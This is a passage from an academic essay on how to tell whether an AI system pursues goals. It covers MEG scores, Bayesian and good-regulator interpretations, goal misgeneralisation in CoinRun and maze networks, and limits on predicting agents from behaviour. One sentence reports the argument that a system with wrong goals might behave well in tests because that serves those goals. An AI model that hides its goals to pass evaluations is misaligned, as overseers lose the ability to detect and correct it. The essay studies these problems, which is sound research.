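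But "alternate between left and right" is also a short description. A robot that alternates would keep a high score for having alternation as its goal, unless the observer also scores the rule "alternate" as a goal-free explanation with its own penalty, as Orseau and colleagues do when they compare agents with devices. The result also depends on the language of the descriptions, since cheese-seeking has a shorter description in a language with a word for cheese. Armstrong and Mindermann's result also implies that a penalty on length alone cannot separate a goal pursued badly from the opposite goal pursued well.

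An observer can also fit a goal to part of the behaviour and test it on the rest, which exposes goals that fit only the data used to choose them. If a robot twitches at random, a goal fitted to its first 20 twitches will predict the next 20 no better than chance. But the robot with the fixed sequence repeats it on every run, so the goal of making those twitches predicts every new run perfectly. That goal is still a redescription, because the goal-free rule "it makes these twitches" predicts the new runs just as well. New data help distinguish the two only where they make different predictions.

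Ordinary held-out data may contain few such cases, since the system's own choices determine which situations it meets. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores for this reason. For example, two mice might follow the same rules everywhere except at the first junction. One turns into a corridor where those rules lead straight to cheese, and the other into a corridor where they lead to aimless wandering. The first mouse scores highly and the second close to zero, although each would behave like the other if moved to the other corridor.

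### Beliefs that have to update consistently

These remedies all restrict the goals or the data. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, restrict the beliefs an observer can ascribe. They start with a machine whose internal state updates, possibly at random, after each input. The observer supplies a model φ of how some hidden feature of the world, h, produces the inputs, and an interpretation map ψ that assigns each internal state a probability distribution over h. That distribution is the machine's "belief".

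The observer can't choose the map freely, because the beliefs have to change as Bayes' rule requires. If the hidden feature stays constant, and the machine can move from state y to state y′ on receiving input s, then

$$\psi(h\mid y')=\frac{\psi(h\mid y)\,\phi(s\mid h)}{\sum_{h'}\psi(h'\mid y)\,\phi(s\mid h')}.$$

One of their examples is a counter, which we can imagine recording coin tosses. It goes up by one after heads and down by one after tails. The observer supposes that the coin lands heads either 75% or 25% of the time. When the counter reads k, the observer assigns it a belief of 3^k/(1 + 3^k) that the coin favours heads. That is 0.5 at zero, 0.75 at one and 0.9 at two. If the counter reads one and the next toss is tails, Bayes' rule lowers the belief from 0.75 to 0.5, which is the belief assigned at zero. Every other step also follows Bayes' rule, because each head triples the odds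 and each tail divides them by three.

Suppose a machine has two states, "up" and "down". After a coin lands heads, it moves to "up" 90% of the time and to "down" 10% of the time, and after tails it does the reverse. Although its state looks like a slightly unreliable record of the last toss, the machine can be consistently interpreted as following Bayes' rule only in a trivial way, with the same belief whatever happens to it. If it is in "up" and receives heads, Bayes' rule gives one posterior, but the machine may move to either state, so both states must encode that posterior.

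Virgo and colleagues prove that a finite machine has only trivial interpretations if every input can take it from any state to any other. The probabilities of these moves don't matter as long as none is zero, so an error rate of one in a million has the same effect as one in ten. Nearly every physical device makes occasional errors, so the condition for a non-trivial interpretation is much too strict for most real systems. They expect similar conditions to exist for approximate reasoning but don't supply one.

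The condition is otherwise easy to meet. A more general version allows the hidden feature to change over time, and a switch that is on after a cold reading and off after a warm one passes it. If the observer assumes that the reading is always correct, the switch "believes" that the room is cold or warm. Inputs with zero probability under the beliefs attributed to a machine create another loophole. If a machine is interpreted as certain that the coin has two heads, no posterior is defined after tails, so the condition allows the machine to do anything next.

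The interpretation also isn't unique. An observer could assume that the coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and assign the counter a belief of 9^k/(1 + 9^k). At a count of one, this belief is 90% instead of 75%, and both interpretations are consistent. Virgo and colleagues accept that the internal dynamics can't determine which is correct, but leave open that a designer's intentions or an evolutionary history might.

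Virgo and colleagues' approach does solve one problem in the free-energy tradition, where the thermometer's belief was automatically correct in any room. Their condition depends only on the machine's internal dynamics, so the machine's beliefs can be wrong. If someone swaps the coin for one that lands heads 60% of the time, the counter keeps its old model and will become far too confident.

### From beliefs to goals

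*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) extends the approach to machines that act. The observer also supplies a reward, which depends on the hidden state and the action. An interpretation is consistent if the machine's beliefs update correctly and its output in every internal state is the action with the highest expected long-term reward under the belief assigned to that state. The machine never has to observe the reward.

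They show that such machines exist by building one from a decision problem that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. Its internal state is a number between 0 and 1, and they interpret it as the probability that the world is in the first of two hidden states. The machine receives one of two inputs and outputs one of two actions, depending on whether its state is above or below 0.1188. For instance, if its state is 0 and it receives the first input, its state changes to 0.25, as Bayes' rule requires.

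To see what the extra condition excludes, suppose the coin counter also outputs a guess about which side the coin favours. If it outputs "heads" when the count is above zero and "tails" when it is below, it is optimal for a reward of 1 for each correct guess. Suppose instead that it outputs "heads" at odd counts and "tails" at even ones. Its guess is then "heads" at beliefs of 0.25 and 0.75, but "tails" at 0.5. If the reward depends only on the coin's bias and the guess, this can be optimal only if both guesses earn the same reward whatever the bias. The beliefs therefore limit which goals the observer can ascribe, which improves on fitting a reward to the behaviour alone.

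An observer can still get around the limit. The definition allows a reward that is the same for every action, and with such a reward the odd-even counter passes. The observer can also add a second hidden feature, whether the number of tosses so far is odd or even, and reward the counter for reporting it. Biehl and Virgo note that even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as believing it influences the world.

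### Every good regulator has a model, however trivial

Successful control alone doesn't show that a system has a model of the world. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that anything that regulates a system well must also be a model of it, but their theorem covers only regulators that aren't unnecessarily complex. Researchers in artificial life have also built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model.

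Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version of the theorem that covers all good regulators, but with a weaker notion of having a model. The observer first picks a "good set" of combined states of the agent and its environment, such as those in which the room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty group of combined states that the dynamics never lead out of. Virgo and colleagues then assign the agent a belief at each of its internal states, consisting of the environment states paired with that internal state in the group. Each belief specifies which environment states are possible, but not how probable they are.

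A simple thermostat illustrates this. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on at 20 degrees or below and off at 22 or above, and otherwise leaves it as it is. Once it is running, the room is at 20 or 21 whenever the heater is on, and at 21 or 22 whenever it is off. So a thermostat in the "on" state "believes" that the room is at 20 or 21.

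If the next reading is 21, an ideal reasoner would conclude that the room is at exactly 21, but the thermostat stays on and its belief is still "20 or 21". The theorem allows this because an agent may forget information as long as it never rules out something its evidence leaves possible. With beliefs defined this way, an agent is a good regulator exactly when its beliefs update consistently and always imply that its goal is satisfied.

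But the model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so even a complicated belief about the door's possible positions would stay the same whatever happened to the doorstop. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue and whose next step depends on them. They suggest that most interesting systems fall between the two, but they have no measure of how trivial a model is. Such a measure would do more to distinguish goal pursuit from redescription than the theorem does, because the theorem applies to both the doorstop and the detective.

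The observer also chooses the good set. A thermostat connected to a cooling machine fails if the good set is temperatures between 19 and 25 degrees, but every system passes if the good set contains every possible state. Virgo and colleagues accept that the observer also chooses where to draw the boundary and which group of states to use when there are several. They suggest that studying every possible boundary and goal at once, or scoring the options against one another, might remove these choices. Enactivists would prefer to settle the matter by biology, counting as good only the states in which the system continues to exist.

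### This cheese, any cheese, or no hunger?

Even after trivial goals are ruled out, several sensible ones may fit the same behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard ask what a mouse wants when it runs to some cheese. It might want that particular piece, any piece, or just not to be hungry, and it might want to eat the cheese now or secure it for later. More generally, they ask how an observer can distinguish a goal that consists of some conditions from one that consists of the same conditions and one more. They argue that this is very hard without precise definitions of the goals, and that such definitions may not work outside toy examples. This is one of their reasons for thinking that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

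An instrumentalist can answer that different goals matter only where they lead to different predictions. An experimenter can often create such cases. If someone swaps the cheese for another piece and the mouse still runs to the cheese, its goal wasn't to get that particular piece. To test for hunger, the experimenter can feed the mouse first. Suppose that a hungry mouse always goes to the cheese in ten trials, and that a well-fed mouse goes either way at random in ten more. The goal of getting cheese then has a total MEG score of 2.6, while the goal of relieving hunger scores 6.9 because it predicts when the mouse will stop caring about cheese. To calculate the second score, the observer has to include hunger among the target variables, which MacDermott and colleagues allow. They give a similar example in which an observer can fully recognise the goals of an instruction-following agent only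 by including the instruction.

If two goals make the same predictions in every situation anyone cares about, an instrumentalist sees no further fact about which one the system has. This view is less satisfying when someone may later care about a new situation. In *CoinRun*, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" seemed to describe the same success until someone moved the coin.

Adding conditions to a goal also risks overfitting. A more detailed class of goals can never have a lower maximum score than a simpler class it contains, so an observer who only maximises the score will end up with something like "get cheese on the days of this experiment". Penalising complexity and testing on new data help the observer keep the simpler goal until an extra condition improves predictions.

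Rajcic and Søgaard are right that this leaves some goals indefinite. But "this cheese", "any cheese" and "no hunger" all predict that a hungry mouse will go to the only piece of cheese in the maze, and a mouse that wanders at random doesn't do that. The observer can tell the two mice apart without deciding which description of the first one's goal is best.

### Distance from an ideal agent

*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes measuring agency by how far a system's reward is from an ideal agentic objective. The aim is to detect inner optimisers, which are processes that arise inside a network during training and pursue objectives of their own. Kapelko defines the ideal as a weighted sum of curiosity, empowerment and a term for the inner optimisers' objectives. Kapelko computes this distance with STARC, an existing method that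 ignores differences between rewards that don't affect which policies are best.

Kapelko chose the ideal, left its three weights unspecified, and says other researchers may redefine it. Its main support is a table that assigns familiar instrumental goals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, to curiosity or empowerment. A network whose only aim was to reach the right-hand wall in *CoinRun* could be far from this ideal and still be the sort of inner optimiser that worries safety researchers.

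The derivations have serious gaps. The agent is supposed to minimise the ideal as a loss, but empowerment enters it with a plus sign, so as written the agent would try to minimise its own control. Kapelko describes the function as both smooth and convex, but argues only for smoothness. The paper's conclusion that agency is likely to emerge in training rests largely on theorems about how big a network must be to approximate a smooth function. These theorems don't show which functions training will favour.

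Kapelko didn't measure any trained network. Anyone who did would first have to work out what reward the network is pursuing, and many rewards would fit its behaviour equally well.

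## Whether the goal belongs to the frozen policy or to the process that trained it

Using their causal test, Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but not, in general, the frozen policy it produces, even though the policy is what most people want to test. If engineers change what a game's buttons do, retraining produces a different policy, but without retraining the old policy stays the same and presses the wrong buttons.

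The formal reason is that agents can take a change into account only if it comes before they choose their policies, and a frozen network's policy has already been chosen.

Kenton and colleagues admit that having to consider how a system was made may seem inconvenient, but they defend it as an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. Experiments on *CoinRun* support this. Besides the effect of a few randomly placed coins, the replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough to produce a network that could find them anywhere. The training process therefore responds to where the coins are in a way that gets more of them collected.

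A frozen policy can pursue something its designers never intended. The original *CoinRun* network was trained to collect coins, yet it generally runs past them when they are placed somewhere new. Attributing the goal of collecting coins to the training process, and no goal to the network, doesn't help an engineer predict where the network will go in those cases.

Training rewarded going to the coin and going right equally, because every coin was at the right-hand end, so which policy the agent learned depended on which was easier to learn. A defender of the causal verdict can consistently say that the rightward tendency is a by-product of training and not a goal, but the engineer still has to worry about that tendency.

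### Fixed weights, changing behaviour

A frozen policy can still adapt if it remembers what has happened. Suppose a mouse on a dry floor can't see the cheese, which is on the right with probability q on each run. The mouse repeats its last choice if it found the cheese and switches sides if it didn't. This rule fits in a table with four rows, one for each combination of last choice and result, and the table never changes.

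In the long run this mouse goes right with probability q. If an experimenter moves most of the cheese from the right to the left, so that q falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the mouse goes from choosing right 90% of the time to 10%. If the experimenter instead puts the mouse on a random square regardless of its choice, it finds cheese half the time for any q, and its choices stop depending on q. The mouse therefore meets both conditions for a terminal arrow, and under the causal procedure it would count as choosing in order to get cheese.

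A frozen policy can still count as an agent. The gambler in Kenton and colleagues' repeated game could be a program whose choices adapt to the payouts while its code stays the same. But under the causal definition, it counts as an agent only if the observer treats each change in its memory as a new policy rather than as a new input to a fixed one.

A language model can adapt without a change to its weights because the earlier text in its prompt serves as a memory. Suppose the prompt includes a sentence saying that the left key now moves a character to the right, and the model presses the left key to go right. Its choice has responded to information about what its actions do, but that information came from the sentence rather than from the keys. If the sentence is false, the model will press the wrong key. If someone rewires the keys without updating the prompt, the model can adapt only by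 detecting that its moves are going wrong.

The verdict therefore depends on whether the policy can see the change. Here are three frozen policies for a game character, and what each does when someone changes the game:

| Frozen policy | The coin moves, in plain view | The controls are reversed, with no sign on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Always presses "right" | Same button | Same button |
| Presses the button that normally leads to the coin | New button at once | Same button |
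| Does the same, but swaps buttons after moving the wrong way | New button at once | New button after one wrong step |

Langosco and colleagues used feedforward networks, which carry no information from one screen image to the next, so none of their networks could behave like the last policy. The second policy tracks the coin wherever it goes, and it fails when the controls change only because it receives no information about them. Whether it counts as an agent also depends on whether the modeller treats the coin's position as an ordinary observation or as a mechanism. MacDermott and colleagues complained about this ambiguity.

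### The go-right policy

MEG can score a frozen policy directly, because it doesn't require the policy to adapt. In a simplified level with one choice, left or right, the coin is on the right with probability q. The policy can see where the coin is but always goes right.

Give the coin a utility of +1 and missing it −1. MEG's forecasts for this goal say that the policy will go towards the coin with some probability p. The policy actually does so with probability q, so the best forecast has p = q, and

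$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\text{coin}}=\log 2+q\log q+(1-q)\log(1-q).$$

This is log 2 minus the entropy of the coin's position. For the goal of reaching the right-hand end, the best forecast is that the policy always goes right, which is correct every time.

| Probability that the coin is on the right | Best β for the coin | MEG for the coin | MEG for the right-hand end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∞ | 0.693 | 0.693 |
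| 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.368 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0 | −∞ | 0.693 | 0.693 |

If the coin is always on the right, the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end produce the same forecast, so no amount of training data can distinguish them. Moving the coin so that it is equally likely to be on either side does distinguish them, because each level then doubles the odds in favour of the right-hand end. Ten levels multiply those odds by 1,024.

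In the last row, the policy always misses the coin, and MEG scores this as perfect avoidance. If worse-than-chance scores were given a minus sign, this one would be −0.693.

The falling scores also depend on the policy being able to see the coin. If it couldn't, going right would be the only optimal choice at q = 0.9, and the coin would score the full 0.693. An observer who leaves the coin out of the policy's inputs will therefore miss the difference between the two goals unless the coin is on the right half the time or less.

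Moving the coin rules out the coin as the goal, but it doesn't show that the policy has the goal of reaching the right-hand end. The rule "press right" predicts the same behavior as that goal in every row. Only changing what pressing right leads to, as in the level with the detour, would distinguish the rule from the goal.

### Drawing a blanket around the policy

The free-energy test starts with a boundary between a system and its surroundings, and a frozen network has a clear one. Screen images go in, button presses come out, and training no longer changes the network. This is a reason to treat the network as separate from the process that trained it. But an installed thermostat is separate from its designers in the same way, so the boundary doesn't show that the goal now belongs to the network.

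Whether the policy has beliefs depends on how it works internally. If it always presses right without processing the image, its internal state never changes, so it encodes no belief about the coin. A policy that processes the whole image and still always presses right may encode such a belief.

The free-energy measure treats outcomes with lower surprisal as preferred. At q = 0.9, the surprisal is 0.105 for ending a level with the coin and 2.303 for ending it without the coin, so the policy seems to prefer having the coin by 2.20. At q = 0.5, the two surprisals are equal and the preference disappears, although the policy is unchanged. The difference in surprisal is always twice MEG's best β for the coin, because the two utilities differ by 2. For this policy, then, the blanket test adds a boundary, but its measure of preference adds no information beyond MEG's β.

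### Goal misgeneralisation in trained networks

The trained version of this policy is the *CoinRun* network, which Langosco and colleagues (2022) presented as one of the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system stays competent in a new environment but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network on mazes with cheese always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network still went to the corner. They then trained other networks with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner. As the region grew, the networks did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

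Another network learned to collect keys and open chests, but was rewarded only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test levels there were twice as many keys as chests, and the network went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the level trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory.

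To find out what the *CoinRun* network was heading for, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the right-hand end permeable. The network passed through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it reached it, whereas a network whose goal was the wall should have stopped there or come back.

The designers rewarded the coin, but the policy went right. The critic, the part of the system that predicted reward during training, gave its highest values to positions at the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference. Attributing the policy's behaviour to "the training process" therefore leaves open which part of that process is meant, since the critic helped to train the policy but its values didn't match the policy's apparent goal.

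The network may not have ignored the coin completely. Langosco and colleagues found that it missed the coin and ran on to the end less often than they would expect from a policy that could not detect the coin. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that their network's small advantage over the random rightward program came from learning to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. Neither result suggests that the coin had much influence.

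Langosco and colleagues also gave a formal definition that treats frozen policies as possible agents. A policy misgeneralises if it earns little reward in the new environment but the agent explanation of Orseau and colleagues still predicts its behaviour better than the device explanation. They tested this on paths through a small grid. A path that led reliably to the goal's old location had a surprisal of 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, so it counted as goal-directed. A path that broke down when the starting point moved had surprisals of 72 and 69 respectively, and the method put the probability of an agent at about 7%.

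This is the opposite of the causal test's result, and it fits the way engineers talk about such failures. But the researchers could calculate the score only in the grid, so the *CoinRun* network has none. They warn that in larger environments, sensible prior weights for the possible goals are hard to choose and the computation soon becomes intractable.

### Goals left over from earlier training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether trained networks' preferences are consistent in situations that training never covered. They trained networks to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained some of them again on a different object. Afterwards, they put each network in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first, with 100 runs for each of 276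 pairs.

To check for coherence, they gave each object a score and assumed that

$$P(A\text{ chosen over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}(A)-\text{score}(B))}}.$$

If A scores 2, B scores 1 and C scores 0, a network should choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. A network with no consistent preferences wouldn't fit any set of scores. Brown and Young fitted scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the network would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were correct for 89.73% of those pairs.

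This is better evidence for goals in a frozen policy than the *CoinRun* result. The mazes vary, so reaching the same object takes different moves each time, and a rule like "press right" wouldn't predict the choices. But something simpler than planning could also explain them, such as a learned attraction to certain shapes and colours.

The networks' preferences also depended on earlier training. Features of the first object kept their value after the second stage of training, even if the second object didn't share them. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each colour and shape has a value, and training on an object raises the values of its features until their total reaches a fixed level.

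Suppose that level is 4 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red diamond gives "red" and "diamond" a value of 2 each. If the next object is a black cross, "black" and "cross" also rise to 2, and the old values stay. If the next object is instead a red cross, it already has a value of 2 from being red, so training adds only 2 more, raising "red" to 3 and "cross" to 1. This matches two of their findings: a repeated feature becomes more valuable, and a new feature that appears with it gains less value than it would with another new feature.

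The full model also allows some features to be learned faster than others. It has 57 fitted parameters shared across 298 networks, and it predicted preferences from training histories better than a version that used only the last stage. A version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so order explains only a small part of the variation.

If these findings hold more widely, the most recent training objective is a poor guide to what a frozen policy will pursue. The training history explains the policy's preferences, but the policy still has them in new mazes after training ends. The experiments used one type of network and one random seed for each training history, and some details depend on the setting. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas a maze network that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach yellow lines chose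 a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

### A language model built to generalise badly

In language models, too, training can improve behaviour under one condition and ruin it under another. To show this, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, trained a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, on examples from two characters. Alice correctly answers multiple-choice questions labelled "A" and refuses to answer those labelled "B". Bob does the reverse. The trained model answered as each character about half the time.

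Training then rewarded correct answers to questions with label A. The model almost always became Alice. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on those questions and fell from 0.40 to 0 on the same questions with label B. Rewarding answers to questions with label B had the opposite effect. The questions were identical apart from the label, so the model hadn't lost the ability to answer them.

The reward depended only on correct answers to label-A questions. Alice's refusals accompanied her correct answers because the examples had linked the two. Like the tendency to move right in *CoinRun*, the refusals can't be inferred from the reward.

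Barzdukas and colleagues support this with a simple mathematical model in which the policies are fixed and training changes only how often each one is used. Policies that earn less than the maximum reward gradually disappear. If two policies tie for the maximum, the one that starts out more common keeps increasing its lead. In *CoinRun*, a small early lead for "go right" over "go to the coin" could therefore grow during training even though both earned the same reward. But a real network's policies aren't fixed in advance, so this is only a possible explanation.

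They also built a model whose questions carried dates from 2024 to 2027. Training on questions from 2025 improved its answers for that year but not for 2026 or 2027, and further training on 2026 didn't help with 2027. A frozen policy is usually retrained when conditions change, but retraining this model on one year's questions would always leave its answers for the next year no better. The researchers built this failure in, so the experiment shows that such a system can exist, but not that ordinary training would produce one.

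### How much behaviour can predict

These failures raise the question of how much we can learn about a system's future behaviour by watching it in familiar conditions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive exact limits on such predictions for an idealised agent. They assume that the agent acts on a causal model of the world and always chooses the action it expects to have the highest utility. The observer knows the utility function, which ranges from 0 to 1. The agent is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the results of each action in the familiar environment, and it knows when the environment changes.

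Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. In the familiar environment, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure status, Z = 1. With treatment 1, 40% of all patients both have Z = 1 and recover, compared with 20% with treatment 0. Now suppose a second drug gives every patient Z = 1, and the observer wants to know which treatment the AI will choose.

The data show how patients who already had Z = 1 respond, but not how the other 60% would respond if a drug changed their status. Anywhere from none to all of them might recover, so the AI may expect a recovery rate from 0.4 to 1 with treatment 1, and from 0.2 to 0.8 with treatment 0. Because these ranges overlap, the observer can't rule out either choice.

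For a case like this, where the agent has no further information about the patient, the general condition for ruling out an action d* is that some other action d satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_d[Y\mid z]\,P_d(z)-\Big(\mathbb{E}_{d^*}[Y\mid z]\,P_{d^*}(z)+1-P_{d^*}(z)\Big)>0.$$

Y is the utility, z is the value that the intervention imposes, and the subscripts show which action the agent takes. The first term is the worst that d could do, and the bracket is the best that d* could do. The left-hand side is 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4 for treatment 1 against treatment 0, and −0.8 for treatment 0 against treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the condition fails for every alternative to d*, the agent could have a causal model that fits all the data and makes d* the best choice.

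The coin example shows how demanding this is. Suppose the agent wants the coin, which is on the left in a fraction 1 − q of the familiar levels. Someone then puts it on the left. The left-hand side for going left over going right is (1 − q) − q, or 1 − 2q. At q = 0.9 this is −0.8, so even an observer who knows the agent wants the coin can't rule out that it will go right. The theorem allows for hidden factors that influence both where the coin appears and what each action achieves. An observer who knows the game has no such factors can predict that the agent will go left. Bellot and colleagues likewise find that assumptions about the causal structure tighten the bounds.

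Observing the agent in several environments also narrows the range. But if the agent learns only that something has changed, and the observer doesn't know how it changed, the observer can't rule out any action, however much data it has.

The result most relevant to *CoinRun* concerns proxy goals. If the agent is pursuing something other than the known utility, an observer who knows nothing about how the two are related again cannot put any bounds on its behaviour in the new environment. Bellot and colleagues get tighter bounds by assuming a link between the two. Suppose that when a patient recovers by the official measure, the AI's own measure agrees at least 90% of the time. The lower bounds on the AI's preference are then −0.64 for treatment 1 over treatment 0 and −0.82 for the reverse. Without the link, both would be −1, the lowest possible value.

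These limits apply to an agent that recalculates its best action after learning of the change, which a frozen policy need not do. The go-right policy would keep going right even if it received information that the coin had moved and reaching the coin were clearly the best outcome. Predicting a frozen network's behaviour therefore requires the further assumption that training produced a policy that will still choose well in the new conditions. In goal misgeneralisation, that assumption fails for the goal the designers intended.

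### MEG under interventions

The bounds suggest that an observer who wants to identify a system's goal should watch it in altered environments as well as familiar ones. MacDermott and colleagues say MEG's main drawback is that it fails to generalise beyond the familiar environment. They propose calculating MEG on data from interventions, but it isn't clear that anyone has done this yet.

Suppose an experimenter runs the go-right policy on equal numbers of levels with the coin always on the right, always on the left, and on either side at random. Over all the levels, the policy goes towards the coin half the time. If the observer fits a single β to all three conditions, the best fit is zero and the coin gets a MEG of 0, while the right-hand end keeps its 0.693. If the observer fits β separately to each condition, the coin's average MEG is 0.46, because perfect avoidance also scores above zero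 in the levels with the coin on the left.

The score also depends on the mix of conditions. If 90% of the levels have the coin on the right and 10% have it on the left, the coin's score rises to 0.368, even with a single β. An observer could avoid this by reporting each goal's worst score across the conditions while keeping β the same. But somebody would still have to choose the conditions, and a false goal that predicts well in all of them would still get a high score.

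Reversing the controls could test the remaining alternative explanation, that the policy follows the rule "press right". Suppose the buttons are reversed in half the levels, and a light on the screen shows when. A policy that uses the light to reach the right-hand end scores 0.693 for that goal. One that always presses the right-hand button reaches that end half the time and scores 0. Without the light, no policy could match its button presses to the controls, so every policy would score 0. The light helps only if the network could learn its meaning during training, because a frozen network without memory can't learn it afterwards.

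Brown and Young's experiment closely resembles this proposal. They fitted one set of scores to each network's choices in some new environments and tested it in others, and their formula for a choice between two objects has the same form as MEG's forecasts for two options. But they modelled which object the network reached, not its individual moves, so they didn't compute MEG. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) doesn't carry out the proposal either, because it compares a model's performance with its abilities and doesn't test whether the same goal predicts the model's behaviour after the environment changes.

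## Whether behaviour is enough or the internals must be examined

Changing the environment can separate two goals that predict different behaviour, but it cannot separate two systems that work differently inside and behave alike in every environment. The planner and the lookup table that an engineer copied from it are an example. Suppose the shortest route to the cheese passes five junctions with two exits each, no other route is as good, and both systems always take it. MEG depends only on the policy and the environment, so both systems score 5 log 2 = 3.47 for reaching the cheese and tie for every other utility function.

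The causal test can't distinguish the planner from the table either, as long as the table has a row for whatever the experimenter does. If the experimenter blocks a corridor in plain view, the planner works out a detour and the table already lists the same one. They behave differently only if the experimenter creates a situation the table doesn't cover or intervenes on the internals. For example, the experimenter can mark a door as locked on the planner's map, and the planner will then avoid every route through that door. The table has no map, so the experimenter would have to rewrite every row that leads through the door to get the same change.

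The result of a free-energy test depends on which parts of the table count as internal. For Friston and colleagues, internal states encode a belief if different histories at the boundary go with different internal histories. A table with one row per history meets that condition perfectly if its internal state is the row in use. It then encodes the full posterior over the maze, although it calculates nothing. But if only the action written in the row counts as internal, thousands of histories share one internal state and the condition fails. Wiring is the usual guide to what is internal. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) describes the common assumption that sparse connections between inside and outside produce the required statistical independence. Even where that assumption holds, it doesn't settle whether the whole row or only its action counts as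 internal.

### Reading behind the blanket

Free-energy theorists hold that internal states are hidden as long as the Markov blanket stays intact (for example, *The inner screen model of consciousness*, 2023).

But an engineer can copy a trained network's activations (the numbers its units compute for a given input) to a file without changing any button press. Strictly, this breaks the blanket, because the file now depends on the internal states by a path that bypasses the screen and the buttons. The internal states were inaccessible only because of where the theorist drew the boundary. *The inner screen model of consciousness* also says that an internal state represents an external one if and only if changes in the internal state lawfully track changes in the external one. An engineer can check this directly in a network.

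An instrumentalist may see no need to examine the internals. If a lookup table and a planner behave the same way in every situation, "it wants the cheese" predicts both equally well, and on this view there is no further question about whether either really wants it.

The realist replies that nobody observes a system in every situation. The lookup table has no row for a maze with one more junction than the engineer allowed for, but the planner can still find the cheese there. Someone who had examined the internals would have known this in advance. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal and colleagues add the safety argument that a system with the wrong goals might behave well in tests because doing so serves those goals.

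An instrumentalist can accept most of this, since the larger maze is just another place where predictions matter. MacDermott and colleagues, who side with Dennett, agree that reverse-engineering a network might identify its goals in a way that still holds when the environment changes. They preferred behavioural measures in 2024 because reverse-engineering methods were still at an early stage. Much of the disagreement is therefore about a practical question, namely how much an observer can learn from the internals beyond what the behaviour already shows.

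### A world model recovered from choices

Behaviour can reveal a lot about what a system must contain. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents that receive a goal as part of their input. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the key, then the door", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how engineers designed or trained the agent, but its environment must be finite and fully visible to it.

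Their proof uses the agent's choices as measurements. Suppose an observer wants to know how often an attempted step to the right succeeds on ice. The observer offers the agent two ways to win, succeeding at most k times in 100 attempts or succeeding more than k times, and the agent has to commit to one at the start. A competent agent picks the likelier. If it switches from "more" to "at most" when k reaches about 75, the step must succeed about three times in four. In general, the observer can recover the probability P of any transition with an error of at most

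$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With P = 0.75 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.20 for goals of depth 11 and 0.065 for goals of depth 101.

Agents that optimise only for the next step are an exception. Richens and colleagues construct one that is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so an observer can learn nothing about those probabilities from its choices.

They also tried the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) accounts for uneven competence with a separate guarantee for each transition, based on the agent's performance on goals that isolate that transition.

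None of this distinguishes the planner from the lookup table. If the table has a row for every combination of goal and history, it has the same policy as the planner, and an observer will recover the same world model from both. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that a policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even an action policy can count as implicitly containing a "world model", and calls the term's meaning surprisingly ambiguous.

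The method used by Richens and colleagues doesn't find goals either, because the observer supplies them. It infers the environment from a policy and its goals, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and an environment. The *CoinRun* network doesn't accept instructions, so an observer couldn't give it the goals the method requires.

### Changing a plan inside a network

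To find out whether a network uses a plan, researchers can change the plan and see whether the network's behaviour changes. Bush, Chung and colleagues did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so it helps to think ahead. The network had no built-in model of the game, but earlier researchers had found that networks of this type play better with extra time to compute before moving.

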